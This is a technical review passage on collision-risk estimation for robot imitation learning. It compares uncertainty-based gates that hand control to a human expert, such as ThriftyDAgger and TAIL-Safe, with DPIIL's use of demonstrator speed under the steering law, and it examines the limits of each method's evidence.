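The same approach works with collision as the outcome. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained networks to predict from a camera image and a planned sequence of movements whether a drone or a small car would hit something within the next few steps. A planner scored many such sequences and chose the one with the best score, so the vehicle learned by trial and error rather than imitation.

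The networks output a score $f$, which the logistic function $L$ turns into a probability. Kahn and colleagues trained several networks on different random samples of the data, ran each with dropout, and added the spread of the scores to their mean:

$$\tilde P=L\Big(\mathbb E[f]+\lambda\sqrt{\text{Var}[f]}\Big),\qquad L(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose the mean score is −2, which corresponds to a collision probability of 12%. With $\lambda=1$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, the cautious estimate is 18%. If the scene is unfamiliar and the standard deviation is 3, the estimate rises to 73%. The standard deviation here measures variation in collision predictions, whereas an ensemble policy measures variation in actions. These can differ, because two networks can output the same action but different collision predictions.

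The cost of a plan includes $\tilde P$ multiplied by the square of the speed, so the vehicle slows down where a collision is likely or the networks are unsure, and the crashes it learns from are gentler. In simulation, a drone trained with the uncertainty term crashed at lower speeds than one trained without it, although too large a $\lambda$ made it fly too slowly. Replacing the uncertainty with a constant gave a much worse trade-off between speed and safety, which is good evidence that the uncertainty reflected the surroundings and was not just a general penalty on speed.

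The results on real vehicles are more modest. With the uncertainty term, a drone learning to fly around one obstacle had considerably fewer crashes but took longer to reach the desired speed. The small car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m per second with the term, but it eventually avoided collisions in nearly 70% of runs with or without it. Each result combines only two complete experiments. Slowing down also helps only if a slow contact does little harm, which may not be true of a fragile part.

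A network can instead predict whether a collision is still avoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) trained a backup policy in simulation to dodge obstacles. They then generated random situations, and in each one they let the arm take one random action and ran the backup policy for two seconds. They trained a *risk network* to predict from the situation and the action whether that run would end in a collision. In use, the backup policy takes over whenever the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

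This differs from collision risk as defined earlier, which assumes that the original policy stays in control. It suits a gate better because the policy can keep control for as long as a takeover would still work. But the calculation assumes that a fast program takes over, so a person would need an earlier warning.

Lowering the threshold reduces collisions but interferes more with the task. In one simulation, the arm had to reach a series of targets next to a person whose hands moved without regard to the robot. With the backup policy replacing 10% of its actions, the trained arm collided every 96 seconds on average and reached 0.79 targets per second. With 16% of actions replaced, the average time between collisions rose to 191 seconds, but the arm reached only 0.49 targets per second. A collision every three minutes would still be unacceptable in a workplace. Kiemel and colleagues point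 out that wrong predictions by the risk network add another source of error. Simulating the escape at every step avoids that error if the obstacles' movements are known. But with a two-second look-ahead, the computation took more than twice as long as the robot's movement, which is too slow for real-time use.

*CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) predicts collisions between a robot's two arms, or between an arm and an object it holds. Its network estimates the probability of contact, the smallest distance and the time until contact, which a gate needs to decide whether a handover can still work. Across five real tasks and six vision-language-action models, with 30 trials for each variant, the collision rate fell from 54% to 23% and the success rate rose from 45% to 61%. The system also moves the arms back to safety and retrains the policy, so not all of the improvement comes from better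 alarms. The problem is easier in one respect than that of the ring's second peg, because the shape of the robot's own arms is known.

### TAIL-Safe

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, judge a run by its worst moment. Their system scores each state and action on three criteria:

- *Visibility* is high when the object is near the centre of the camera image.
- *Recognizability* is high when the policy's internal features resemble those from the demonstrations.
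- *Graspability* is high when the action would bring the gripper close to a good grasp.

A small network combines the scores with weights that change during the task. Visibility matters most on the approach but has to count for less during the grasp, when the gripper blocks the view. The weighted sum minus a learned threshold gives a score $h$, which is positive when all is well. A second network then estimates the lowest score still to come:

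$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\min\big(h(s_t,a_t),\ \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))\big)$$

Suppose the scores over the next four steps are 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. The system intervenes before the third step because the minimum is negative, even though the sum is 1.0. Without calling a human, it changes the proposed action through small adjustments in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest, and stops the robot if ten adjustments aren't enough.

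The training data came from a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the real scene that Ahmed and Begum built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran the policy in the twin about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 cm, rotating them by up to 30 degrees and adding noise. About 40% of the runs failed, which provided about 200 failures without risk to the robot. The runs took two hours to collect.

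They tested the system on picking a particular sweet out of clutter and on placing an object in a bowl. In both tasks, success rose from 20–25% to 100%, over 200 simulated trials and 50 real ones per condition. The baseline percentages contain a mistake, since 25% of 50 trials is 12.5, but the error is small compared with the improvement. After 50 successes in 50 real trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%.

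Ahmed and Begum also tested the variance of five policies as an alarm on 480 runs of the sweet-picking task. Its AUROC was 0.525, barely better than guessing, because the networks tended to agree on the same wrong action. TAIL-Safe's own estimate had an AUROC of 0.999. Some of the other detection results may be too favourable, because the network that weights the criteria may have been tested on its training data. Both sets are listed as 270 runs, 152 safe and 118 unsafe. The paper gives the warning time as 410 milliseconds before failure in one place and 23 in another. Either could be enough for automatic correction but would leave a person little time to take over.

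None of the three criteria measures clearance, so all three scores can stay high even if the gripper knocks over a neighbouring object on the way to a good grasp. For insertion tasks, Ahmed and Begum suggest replacing graspability with a measure of alignment. That would suit the ring problem better, but somebody would have to decide how much misalignment the gap allows.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) learns from results without criteria of this kind. One network estimates risk from the current camera images, and another predicts, before the robot acts, how the planned actions will change that estimate. On three real tasks, balanced accuracy was 71%, 90% and 80%. This was about the same as the best older method on each task, but no single older method did as well on all three. In one simulated test, replacing the planned actions with those from another run reduced balanced accuracy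 from 76% to 67%, so the prediction depends on the planned actions.

ReAP needs only one label per run, so the data takes little work to prepare. In a successful run the training target is zero throughout, and in a failed run it rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the ring hits the peg halfway through a failed run, the target at that moment is 0.5, and it keeps rising after the contact ends. These targets can teach a network to recognise a run that is going badly, but they don't mark the moment before contact.

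### What the failures cost

All of these networks need examples of failure, whereas a score like Römer and colleagues' FIPER needs only successful runs. Oh and Matsubara object that ThriftyDAgger's estimate requires the robot to go through "hundreds of collisions". In their own simulation, 78% of training runs succeeded with ThriftyDAgger and 73% with a variance gate, and they attribute the small advantage to a lack of such experience.

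The ThriftyDAgger paper suggests a smaller number. For the peg task, the policy performed ten test runs without help after every 2,000 training steps, or about 50 in all. Ten of the 86 training runs with a person available failed. Even if every test run had failed too, there would have been only about 60 failures. Hoque and colleagues didn't count contacts, and a ring can hit the cylinder several times in one run, so "hundreds" could still be right. The objection still holds for a real robot, where even 60 jammed rings might be too many.

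ThriftyDAgger trained on a real robot in the cable test, but that doesn't refute the objection. The software kept the robot's tool at least 1 cm from the centre of each peg to prevent collisions, using positions that an engineer had supplied. The risk network therefore learned about other kinds of failure.

Simulation can supply many collisions without damaging a robot. *CoFreeVLA* trained its network on 200,000 simulated samples, then adjusted it on 350 real runs. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) used three million simulated samples to train a network that predicts whether an arm can brake without hitting itself, and reached 99.3% accuracy. Both rely on accurate models of the robot's own shape, which are easier to get right than a copy of its surroundings. In TAIL-Safe's tests, the simulated copy had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Ahmed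 and Begum argue that errors of less than about 5 mm in an object's position cause only limited changes in their score. That is reasonable for picking up a sweet, but 5 mm is more than twice the clearance for the ring.

Near misses can replace some of the collisions as training data. Suppose the ring's sideways error has a standard deviation of 1 mm and the clearance is 2 mm. In 40 descents, only about two will touch the peg, and the other 38 will all get the same yes-or-no label, however close they came. If each label is instead the smallest distance to the peg, all 40 descents help to show where the danger begins. *SIGN* (2025), which trains a drone to avoid obstacles, reports that yes-or-no labels alone gave poor predictions that didn't change smoothly with distance. Its network learned from an equal mixture of those labels and ones based on distance. *CoFreeVLA* also includes extra samples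 in which the arms nearly touch. Measuring the distances requires an environment model, but only during training, so motion-capture cameras could provide it and then be removed.

Human takeovers can also substitute for real collisions in the training data. In Kahn and colleagues' drone experiment, a pilot took over when a crash seemed imminent, and the software recorded each intervention as a collision. This protects the drone, but the network then learns to predict when the pilot would intervene, rather than when the drone would crash. The software records a harmless flight as a crash if the pilot takes over too early, and the network won't learn to recognize hazards that the pilot overlooks, such as a thin cable.

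### Away from the training data

A network that predicts failure is also learned, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar states. Kahn and colleagues warn that an ordinary collision predictor may classify an unsafe place as safe if its training data included nothing similar. They therefore add the spread between networks' predictions, and ThriftyDAgger keeps its novelty condition for the same reason. TAIL-Safe's estimate becomes unreliable when objects are more than 5 cm or 30 degrees from their usual positions.

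The predictor can also become outdated as the policy trains. An early policy might jam the ring because it arrives several centimetres off course, whereas a later one misses by a millimetre or two. The early policy's failures are of little use for predicting the later one's, so ThriftyDAgger keeps collecting test runs as the policy improves. But a better policy fails less often, so it takes more runs to find each new failure.

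Neither a novelty score nor new data helps if the inputs omit something that affects the risk. Suppose a risk network with the ring policy's twelve inputs has trained only on the workbench where the second peg leaves 20 mm of clearance. On the bench with 2 mm, it would predict almost no risk, and the novelty score would stay low because the inputs resemble the training data. A camera that shows the second peg would let the network tell the benches apart, but it would still need failures or near misses from the 2 mm bench to learn that the smaller clearance is riskier.

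## Reading clearance from how fast the demonstrator moves

A network that learns from outcomes needs failures or near misses, but successful demonstrations may contain some of the same information. Someone threading a ring onto a peg carries it quickly across the open table and slows down just above the peg. If people slow down mainly because they have little room, their speed at each point indirectly measures clearance, and the robot can use it without a distance sensor and without hitting anything. This idea is the basis of DPIIL (Demonstrator-perceived Precision-aware Interactive Imitation Learning), a gate built by Oh and Matsubara.

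### The steering law

People are less accurate when they move faster, so they slow down when a task requires accuracy. Psychologists call this the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. A simple explanation is that people need time to see and correct an error, and a fast-moving hand may cross the boundary before they can react.

Accot and Zhai (1997), in *Beyond Fitts' Law*, measured the trade-off for movements between two boundaries. Thirteen people used a stylus to draw a line through a straight tunnel on a screen. Measured on the tablet under their hand, the tunnels were 1 to 4.5 cm wide and 12.5 to 50 cm long. For a tunnel of length $A$ and width $W$, the time in milliseconds was close to

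$$T=-188+78\,\frac{A}{W}$$

Moving through a tunnel 50 cm long and 2.5 cm wide takes about 1.4 seconds by this formula. Halving the width raises the time to 2.9 seconds. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the measured times.

The *steering law* expresses the same relationship as a speed at each point $s$ along the path:

$$v(s)=\frac{W(s)}{\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ is the time the stylus takes to travel one tunnel width. It was about 50 milliseconds in straight tunnels, which gives a speed of 40 cm per second in a tunnel 2 cm wide and 20 cm per second in one 1 cm wide. Speed also rose in proportion to width in narrowing tunnels and in spirals, but $\tau$ was about 70 milliseconds in narrowing tunnels and 110 milliseconds in spirals. People therefore moved through a spiral at less than half their speed in a straight tunnel of the same width.

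In the widest tunnels, speed stopped rising in proportion to width because hand speed has a limit. This matters little for a collision alarm, which doesn't have to distinguish a 20 cm gap from a 50 cm one. The error rates are a bigger concern. People crossed the boundary in 6.4% of trials in the straight tunnels and in almost 18% in the narrowing ones, which were only 4 mm wide at the far end. They slowed down, but not enough to keep the error rate constant, so a demonstrator's speed may understate the danger in the tightest places.

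Drawing on a tablet is also very different from assembly. Liu, Martens and van Liere (2010) describe later work in which the law fitted data from people driving a virtual vehicle. They add that Accot and Zhai had left open whether it applies to handling objects in three dimensions, such as guiding a ring along a curved wire.

### Turning speed into collision risk

DPIIL combines an ensemble policy with a network that predicts the demonstrator's speed. The calculation has four steps:

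1. Compute the demonstrator's speed $v_t$ at each recorded step from the change in position.
2. Train the speed network to predict, from the same inputs as the policy, the mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ of the speed in state $s$.
3. Take the inverse of the predicted speed as the required precision.
4. Multiply the required precision by the ensemble's variance, $\sigma_\pi^2(s)$, to get the collision risk.

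Apart from a constant, the speed network's training error for one recorded step is

$$\frac{(v_t-\mu(s_t))^2}{2\,\sigma(s_t)^2}+\log\sigma(s_t)$$

The network can reduce the first term by predicting a wide spread, but this increases the second term. It therefore learns to predict a wide spread only where people's speeds vary.

Oh and Matsubara tried two formulas for required precision, one based on the mean speed alone and one that adds the standard deviation:

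$$\text{Pre}_{\mu}(s)=\frac{1}{\mu(s)}\qquad\qquad \text{Pre}_{\text{UCB}}(s)=\frac{1}{\mu(s)+\sigma(s)}$$

UCB stands for *upper confidence bound*. People's speed tends to vary less when they move slowly, so both the mean speed and its spread should fall in narrow spaces. If the spread were always the same fraction of the mean, the two formulas would differ only by a constant factor. They give different results where people move slowly but at inconsistent speeds.

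The gate hands control to the expert when the risk exceeds a threshold $\chi$:

$$\text{Risk}(s)=\text{Pre}(s)\,\sigma_\pi^2(s)>\chi$$

The simulations used a threshold that about 20% of the states in the training data exceeded. After each round, the expert's new actions and speeds are added to the dataset, and both the policy and the speed network are retrained.

### Why squaring the speed matters

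The formula for speed in the simulations is the squared distance between successive positions:

$$v_t=\lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert^2$$

The accompanying text calls this the Euclidean norm, which normally means the distance without the square. The square makes a large difference to the alarm. The following argument is inferred from this formula and the steering law, and Oh and Matsubara don't make it.

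Suppose that the ring has a clearance of $c$ on each side, so the width of the path is $2c$. Under the steering law, a demonstrator moves $2c\,\Delta t/\tau$ in one time step of length $\Delta t$. Using the mean squared displacement as the speed, and ignoring people's variability, the risk becomes

$$\text{Risk}=\frac{\sigma_\pi^2}{(2c\,\Delta t/\tau)^2}=\left(\frac{\tau}{2\Delta t}\right)^2\frac{\sigma_\pi^2}{c^2}$$

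The factor in brackets is constant for a given task and person, so a fixed threshold on the risk sets a fixed limit on variance divided by the square of the clearance. A gate for the narrow channel would have to use this ratio, but it couldn't compute it. Without the square, the risk would depend on variance divided by clearance, and the same threshold would be too lax in narrow places or too strict in wide ones.

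| | 20 mm clearance | 2 mm clearance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's speed | 100 mm/s | 10 mm/s | 1/10 |
| Ensemble's variance | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Variance divided by speed | 0.04 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Variance divided by squared speed | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 100 |

Dividing by the squared speed also corrects for the drop in ensemble variance that Hung and colleagues found when an arm slows down. Making the five widely spread proposals in the example ten times smaller cut their variance from 18 to 0.18, but the variance divided by the squared mean is 0.18 at both speeds. So when the policy moves at about the demonstrator's speed, DPIIL's risk is close to a measure of relative disagreement. It rises near the peg only if the networks' disagreement shrinks proportionally less than their speed does.

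### Simulated gaps and a simulated ring

In the first simulation, a disc 0.5 cm across had to pass through a gap 3 cm wide and then one of 1.5 cm, leaving 1.25 cm and 0.5 cm of clearance on each side. The policy's only inputs were the disc's coordinates. A run failed if the disc touched a wall, left the area or ran out of time. Training started with three demonstrations and continued for five rounds, each with 200 further expert actions. Oh and Matsubara repeated the whole experiment ten times and tested each final policy in 100 runs without help:

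| Method | Success during training | Success of the final policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | does not apply | 21% |
| DAgger | 52% | 79% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 73% | 96% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 78% | 95% |
| DPIIL with mean speed | 89% | 89% |
| DPIIL with mean plus spread | 96% | 100% |

The failure rate during training was 27% with EnsembleDAgger and 4% with the better version of DPIIL, close to the rate for HG-DAgger, in which a program decided when to intervene. DPIIL's final policies, however, were not significantly better than those of EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger, and the version that used only mean speed scored lower than both. HG-DAgger's final policy succeeded in only 60% of runs, because its cautious expert kept correcting the policy in the same area.

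Oh and Matsubara also varied the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.001. Success during training depended strongly on the threshold with EnsembleDAgger but much less with DPIIL. This is encouraging, but the two scores have different scales, so the same range of thresholds may cover a large part of one score's distribution and a small part of the other's.

In the second simulation, a UR5e arm had to pick up a ring from varying positions and put it on a peg. DPIIL's estimate of required precision was high at the grasp and the insertion. Its training runs succeeded significantly more often than those of the other methods. Only the version with mean plus spread produced a policy that succeeded more than 90% of the time (93.3%), and it needed over ten times as much data as in the first simulation. *Leveraging Human Risk Sensitivity for Enriching Imitation Learning* (Oh, 2024), a longer account of the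 same experiments, reports no significant difference between the final policies of DPIIL and EnsembleDAgger on this task. The arm could fail only by running out of time, so this simulation tests whether the gate helps it finish the task, not whether the gate prevents contact.

In both simulations, the demonstrations came from a program that the researchers had written to move fast in open areas and slowly in narrow ones. The simulations therefore show that the gate works when the demonstrator's speed indicates clearance, but they can't show that a human demonstrator's speed indicates it.

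### Four people and a real arm

The tests on a real UR5e did use people. Four subjects with experience in robotics taught it to reach a shaft between fixed obstacles and to thread the ring with 2 mm of clearance. Each person gave five demonstrations and then two rounds of corrections. The researchers set the threshold of both gates so that half of the training states called for the expert. This time a collision did count as a failure. The table gives averages over the four people:

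| Method | Success during training, shaft and ring | Success of the final policy, shaft and ring | Handovers during training, shaft and ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | does not apply | 0% and 0% | does not apply |
| EnsembleDAgger | 41% and 40% | 43% and 55% | 16.5 and 20.3 |
| DPIIL with mean speed | 100% and 100% | 83% and 85% | 12.3 and 18.2 |
| DPIIL with mean plus spread | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 10.5 and 16.0 |

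DPIIL did far better than EnsembleDAgger, with fewer handovers. EnsembleDAgger's gate often left the policy in control near the obstacles. The resulting failures ended runs early, so EnsembleDAgger's policies had less training data for the later part of each task. This probably explains why the final policies differed much more than in simulation.

The perfect scores come from a small number of runs. In the ring task, each person supplied 400 corrective actions over the two rounds. If a run lasted the full 200 steps and the person controlled half of them, those actions would fill four runs, or about 16 across all four people. With no failures in 16 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. The final policies had 40 test runs per task, so their true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

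The subjects were also better prepared than most demonstrators would be. They practised with wide clearances and then narrow ones, until they succeeded several times in a row at each level. This taught them how much room they had and probably made their speed a more reliable guide to clearance. A bell after each third of the time limit may have made speed less reliable by encouraging them to hurry, but the gate still worked well.

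The experiment's comparisons are also limited. Menda and colleagues' original rule for EnsembleDAgger limits both the variance and the disagreement with the expert, but Oh and Matsubara used only the variance. They didn't test a gate based on expert disagreement, such as SafeDAgger's, although they argue that this indicator can't detect collision risk either. They also didn't test a gate that used speed without the variance. In a scene where the obstacles never move, calling the person wherever the demonstrators were slow might prevent just as many collisions, although the calls would never stop. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that speed adds useful information to variance, but it doesn't show how much the variance contributes.

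### When people are slow or fast for another reason

Speed is a misleading measure of clearance when a person moves quickly in a narrow place, which Oh and Matsubara acknowledge may happen if the person cares more about finishing than about safety. If that person lowers the ring at 40 mm per second instead of 10, the squared speed is 16 times as high and the estimated risk is 16 times too low. A person who is fast everywhere is less of a problem, because the threshold is a percentile of that person's own data. But if one network learns from several people, a cautious person may move as fast over the open table as a hurried person does beside the peg.

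Such differences between people are common. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, point out that the pace of a demonstration often depends on the operator rather than the task, and that novices hesitate or pause where experienced operators don't. Pauses can strongly affect the speed network because the dataset contains one measurement per time step. Suppose four people pass a spot at 50 mm per second and contribute one measurement each, while a fifth stops there for 20 steps. The mean speed falls to 8.3 mm per second, so the required precision under the formula based on the mean is six times what it would be without the pause. The standard deviation is 18.6 mm per second, so under the formula that uses mean plus spread, the required precision less than doubles. That formula's lower sensitivity to isolated pauses may be one reason it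 did better with real people.

The equipment also affects speed. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), people performed the same task with an eye-surgery instrument, either by hand or through a robot. By the fourth trial, the instrument's median tip speed was 1.2 mm per second by hand and 0.3 mm per second through the robot. Operators using the robot also split the task into 3.5 times as many separate movements. They completed the task faster with practice, but their tip speed didn't detectably change. If a dataset combined both kinds of demonstration, DPIIL's squared speed would make the required precision look 16 times as high for the robot, even though the eye was the same.

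*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a mobile robot remotely slowed down as the connection delay grew, with the first significant drop in speed between 200 and 300 milliseconds. This is consistent with the usual explanation of the steering law, since a longer delay in seeing an error should have the same effect as a larger $\tau$. For a speed network, a poor connection during one session can therefore look like a narrower gap.

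The percentile threshold would adjust to a constant slowdown from remote control, but Moon and colleagues found that the slowdown is uneven. Their model predicts how fast someone with a handheld gripper would follow the path of a remotely controlled arm. Switching to the handheld pace sped the arm up by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases and 1.28 elsewhere, so remote control slows people about 23% more near grasps and releases. This would raise DPIIL's required precision there by about 50% for reasons unrelated to clearance.

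Oh and Matsubara avoided most of this by having the arm follow the person's hand directly. With a joystick, the speed depends partly on how far the stick moves and on the software's settings, so they suggest measuring how long people take to make decisions instead. Oh tested a related idea with a joystick, using software that disturbed the person's commands so that the demonstrations would include recoveries. When the disturbances were equally large everywhere, four people completed 5% of their attempts to insert a shaft into a hole. When the software learned to make the disturbances smaller in risky places, they completed every attempt. However, they had been told to slow the arm progressively as it approached the hole, so this result doesn't show that people using a joystick slow down in narrow places without being told to.

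People also slow down for good reasons unrelated to obstacles. *VOLT* (2026), a method for making learned policies faster, avoids speeding up parts of a task such as carrying a cup of water, which the robot would otherwise spill. It also notes that operators tend to demonstrate slowly in general to avoid mistakes. In *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026), the most sensitive part of folding a shirt was the sleeves, which need precision and a particular speed to keep the cloth from slipping. People also slow down for the bends in Accot and Zhai's spirals. There, $\tau$ was 110 milliseconds, compared with 50 in a straight tunnel, so the squared speed would make a spiral look almost five times as demanding as a straight tunnel of the same width. These cases cause false alarms about collisions, although a supervisor might still want to take over while the robot carries a full cup.

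A change in the surroundings after the demonstrations is more dangerous. The speed network, like the ring policy, has no input for the second peg, so it effectively memorises where people slowed down in one arrangement of obstacles. If someone moves that peg closer, the network still predicts the old speed, so the estimated risk stays low.

DPIIL can also miss errors that all the networks share. When the networks agree, the variance is close to zero, which keeps the estimated risk small however high the required precision is. Oh says the method can't guarantee collision avoidance without sensing the environment, and proposes adding distance sensors.

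### Later uses of speed and variation

No one seems to have independently tested demonstrator speed as a collision alarm yet. Most recent work on the subject aims instead to make robots faster than the people who taught them, which requires finding the parts of a task where it is safe to speed up.

This work does support one of DPIIL's assumptions, that people's changes of pace are regular enough for a network to learn. Moon and colleagues' model predicts speed from the path, camera images and the written instruction. After they removed each demonstration's average speed, the model explained 94% of the remaining variation in a large collection of remotely controlled demonstrations and 92% in a collection made with handheld grippers. The experiment doesn't measure how much of that regularity comes from clearance.

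Other methods don't use the operator's speed. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) report in *DemoSpeedup* that even operators with more than 100 hours of experience can't control a robot arm as fluently as their own hands, because they lack a clear view and a sense of touch. *DemoSpeedup* instead uses the variety of people's actions, since people cross open space in many different ways but behave more consistently when they need precision. It trains a generative policy on the demonstrations, samples many actions for each recorded moment and computes their entropy. It then speeds up high-entropy moments more than low-entropy ones.

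On 11 simulated tasks, policies of one type trained on the adjusted demonstrations ran 2.1 times as fast as the originals, and their average success rate rose from 77% to 82%. Running the original policy at double speed reduced success to 69%. On an insertion task, success rose from 21% to 30% with the entropy method and fell to 13% at double speed. Low entropy therefore seems to identify many of the moments that need care.

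FIPER, the failure detector described earlier, uses entropy in the opposite way. It raises an alarm only when entropy is high, whereas Guo and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign that errors have serious consequences. They can both be right, because high entropy shows that the policy has no clear plan, while low entropy can mean that the task allows only one. But in the second case, an alarm that requires high entropy is least likely to go off where there is the least room for error.

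Consistency can also mislead, because people repeat easy movements in the same way too. *ESPADA* (2025) found that the entropy method marked repetitive but undemanding movements as precise and sped up a delicate grasp of a cup too much. *ESPADA* instead uses language and vision models to identify the parts of a task that need precision. On a real kitchenware task, its policy succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, while the entropy method succeeded in one of 20. *SAIL* (2025) uses simpler signs, slowing the robot when the path is complicated or the gripper is about to open or close. Neither sign would be present when a ring passes close to a second peg on a straight path.

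The spread of positions across demonstrations may be a better guide to clearance than the spread of actions. *Shades of Success* (2026) measures how much successful demonstrations vary in each direction relative to the object and grades a robot's run against that variation. If the ring's sideways position above the peg has a standard deviation of 0.8 mm across the demonstrations, and its distance along the approach has one of 10 mm, an error of 2.4 mm is three standard deviations sideways but only about a quarter of one along the approach. Measuring errors in standard deviations accounts for their direction, which squared disagreement discards, and puts rotations and movements on a common scale.

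If the demonstrations avoided contact, their positions all fitted within the gap. Their spread can therefore make a wide gap look narrow, when people happen to follow the same line, but is unlikely to make a narrow gap look wide. Underestimating the gap is the safer error for a collision alarm. The gap estimate still fails if the obstacles move, and five demonstrations give only a rough estimate of the spread.

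Another option is to ask people directly where the robot should be careful. In *Realtime-VLA V2*, a person adjusts the robot's speed while its policy runs, slowing it from triple to normal speed in critical phases, and a model learns from these adjustments. Because the person isn't moving the arm, their hesitant movements don't affect the data, although their reaction time does. *DUO Policy* (2026) uses human takeovers to mark the steps that need fine control. It defines a state's tolerance as the largest deviation from the expert's commanded position and orientation from which the task can still succeed. This is close to the required precision that DPIIL tries to infer from speed. Both methods need someone to watch the robot during data collection.

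*EgoSpeedUp* (2026) takes its timing from recordings of people doing the task with their own hands. It uses 40 of these recordings per task to adjust 80 robot demonstrations made with a 3D mouse. This removes the mouse's effect on speed, but a hand can have more room than a bulky gripper in the same gap, so clearance estimated from the hand's speed may be too high for the robot.

Retiming demonstrations can also destroy the speed information that DPIIL uses. Uniform acceleration preserves the relative differences in speed, but speeding up some parts more than others changes them, and the clock used by Moon and colleagues removes pauses entirely. An engineer who wants both a faster robot and a speed-based alarm should therefore train the speed network on the original recordings.
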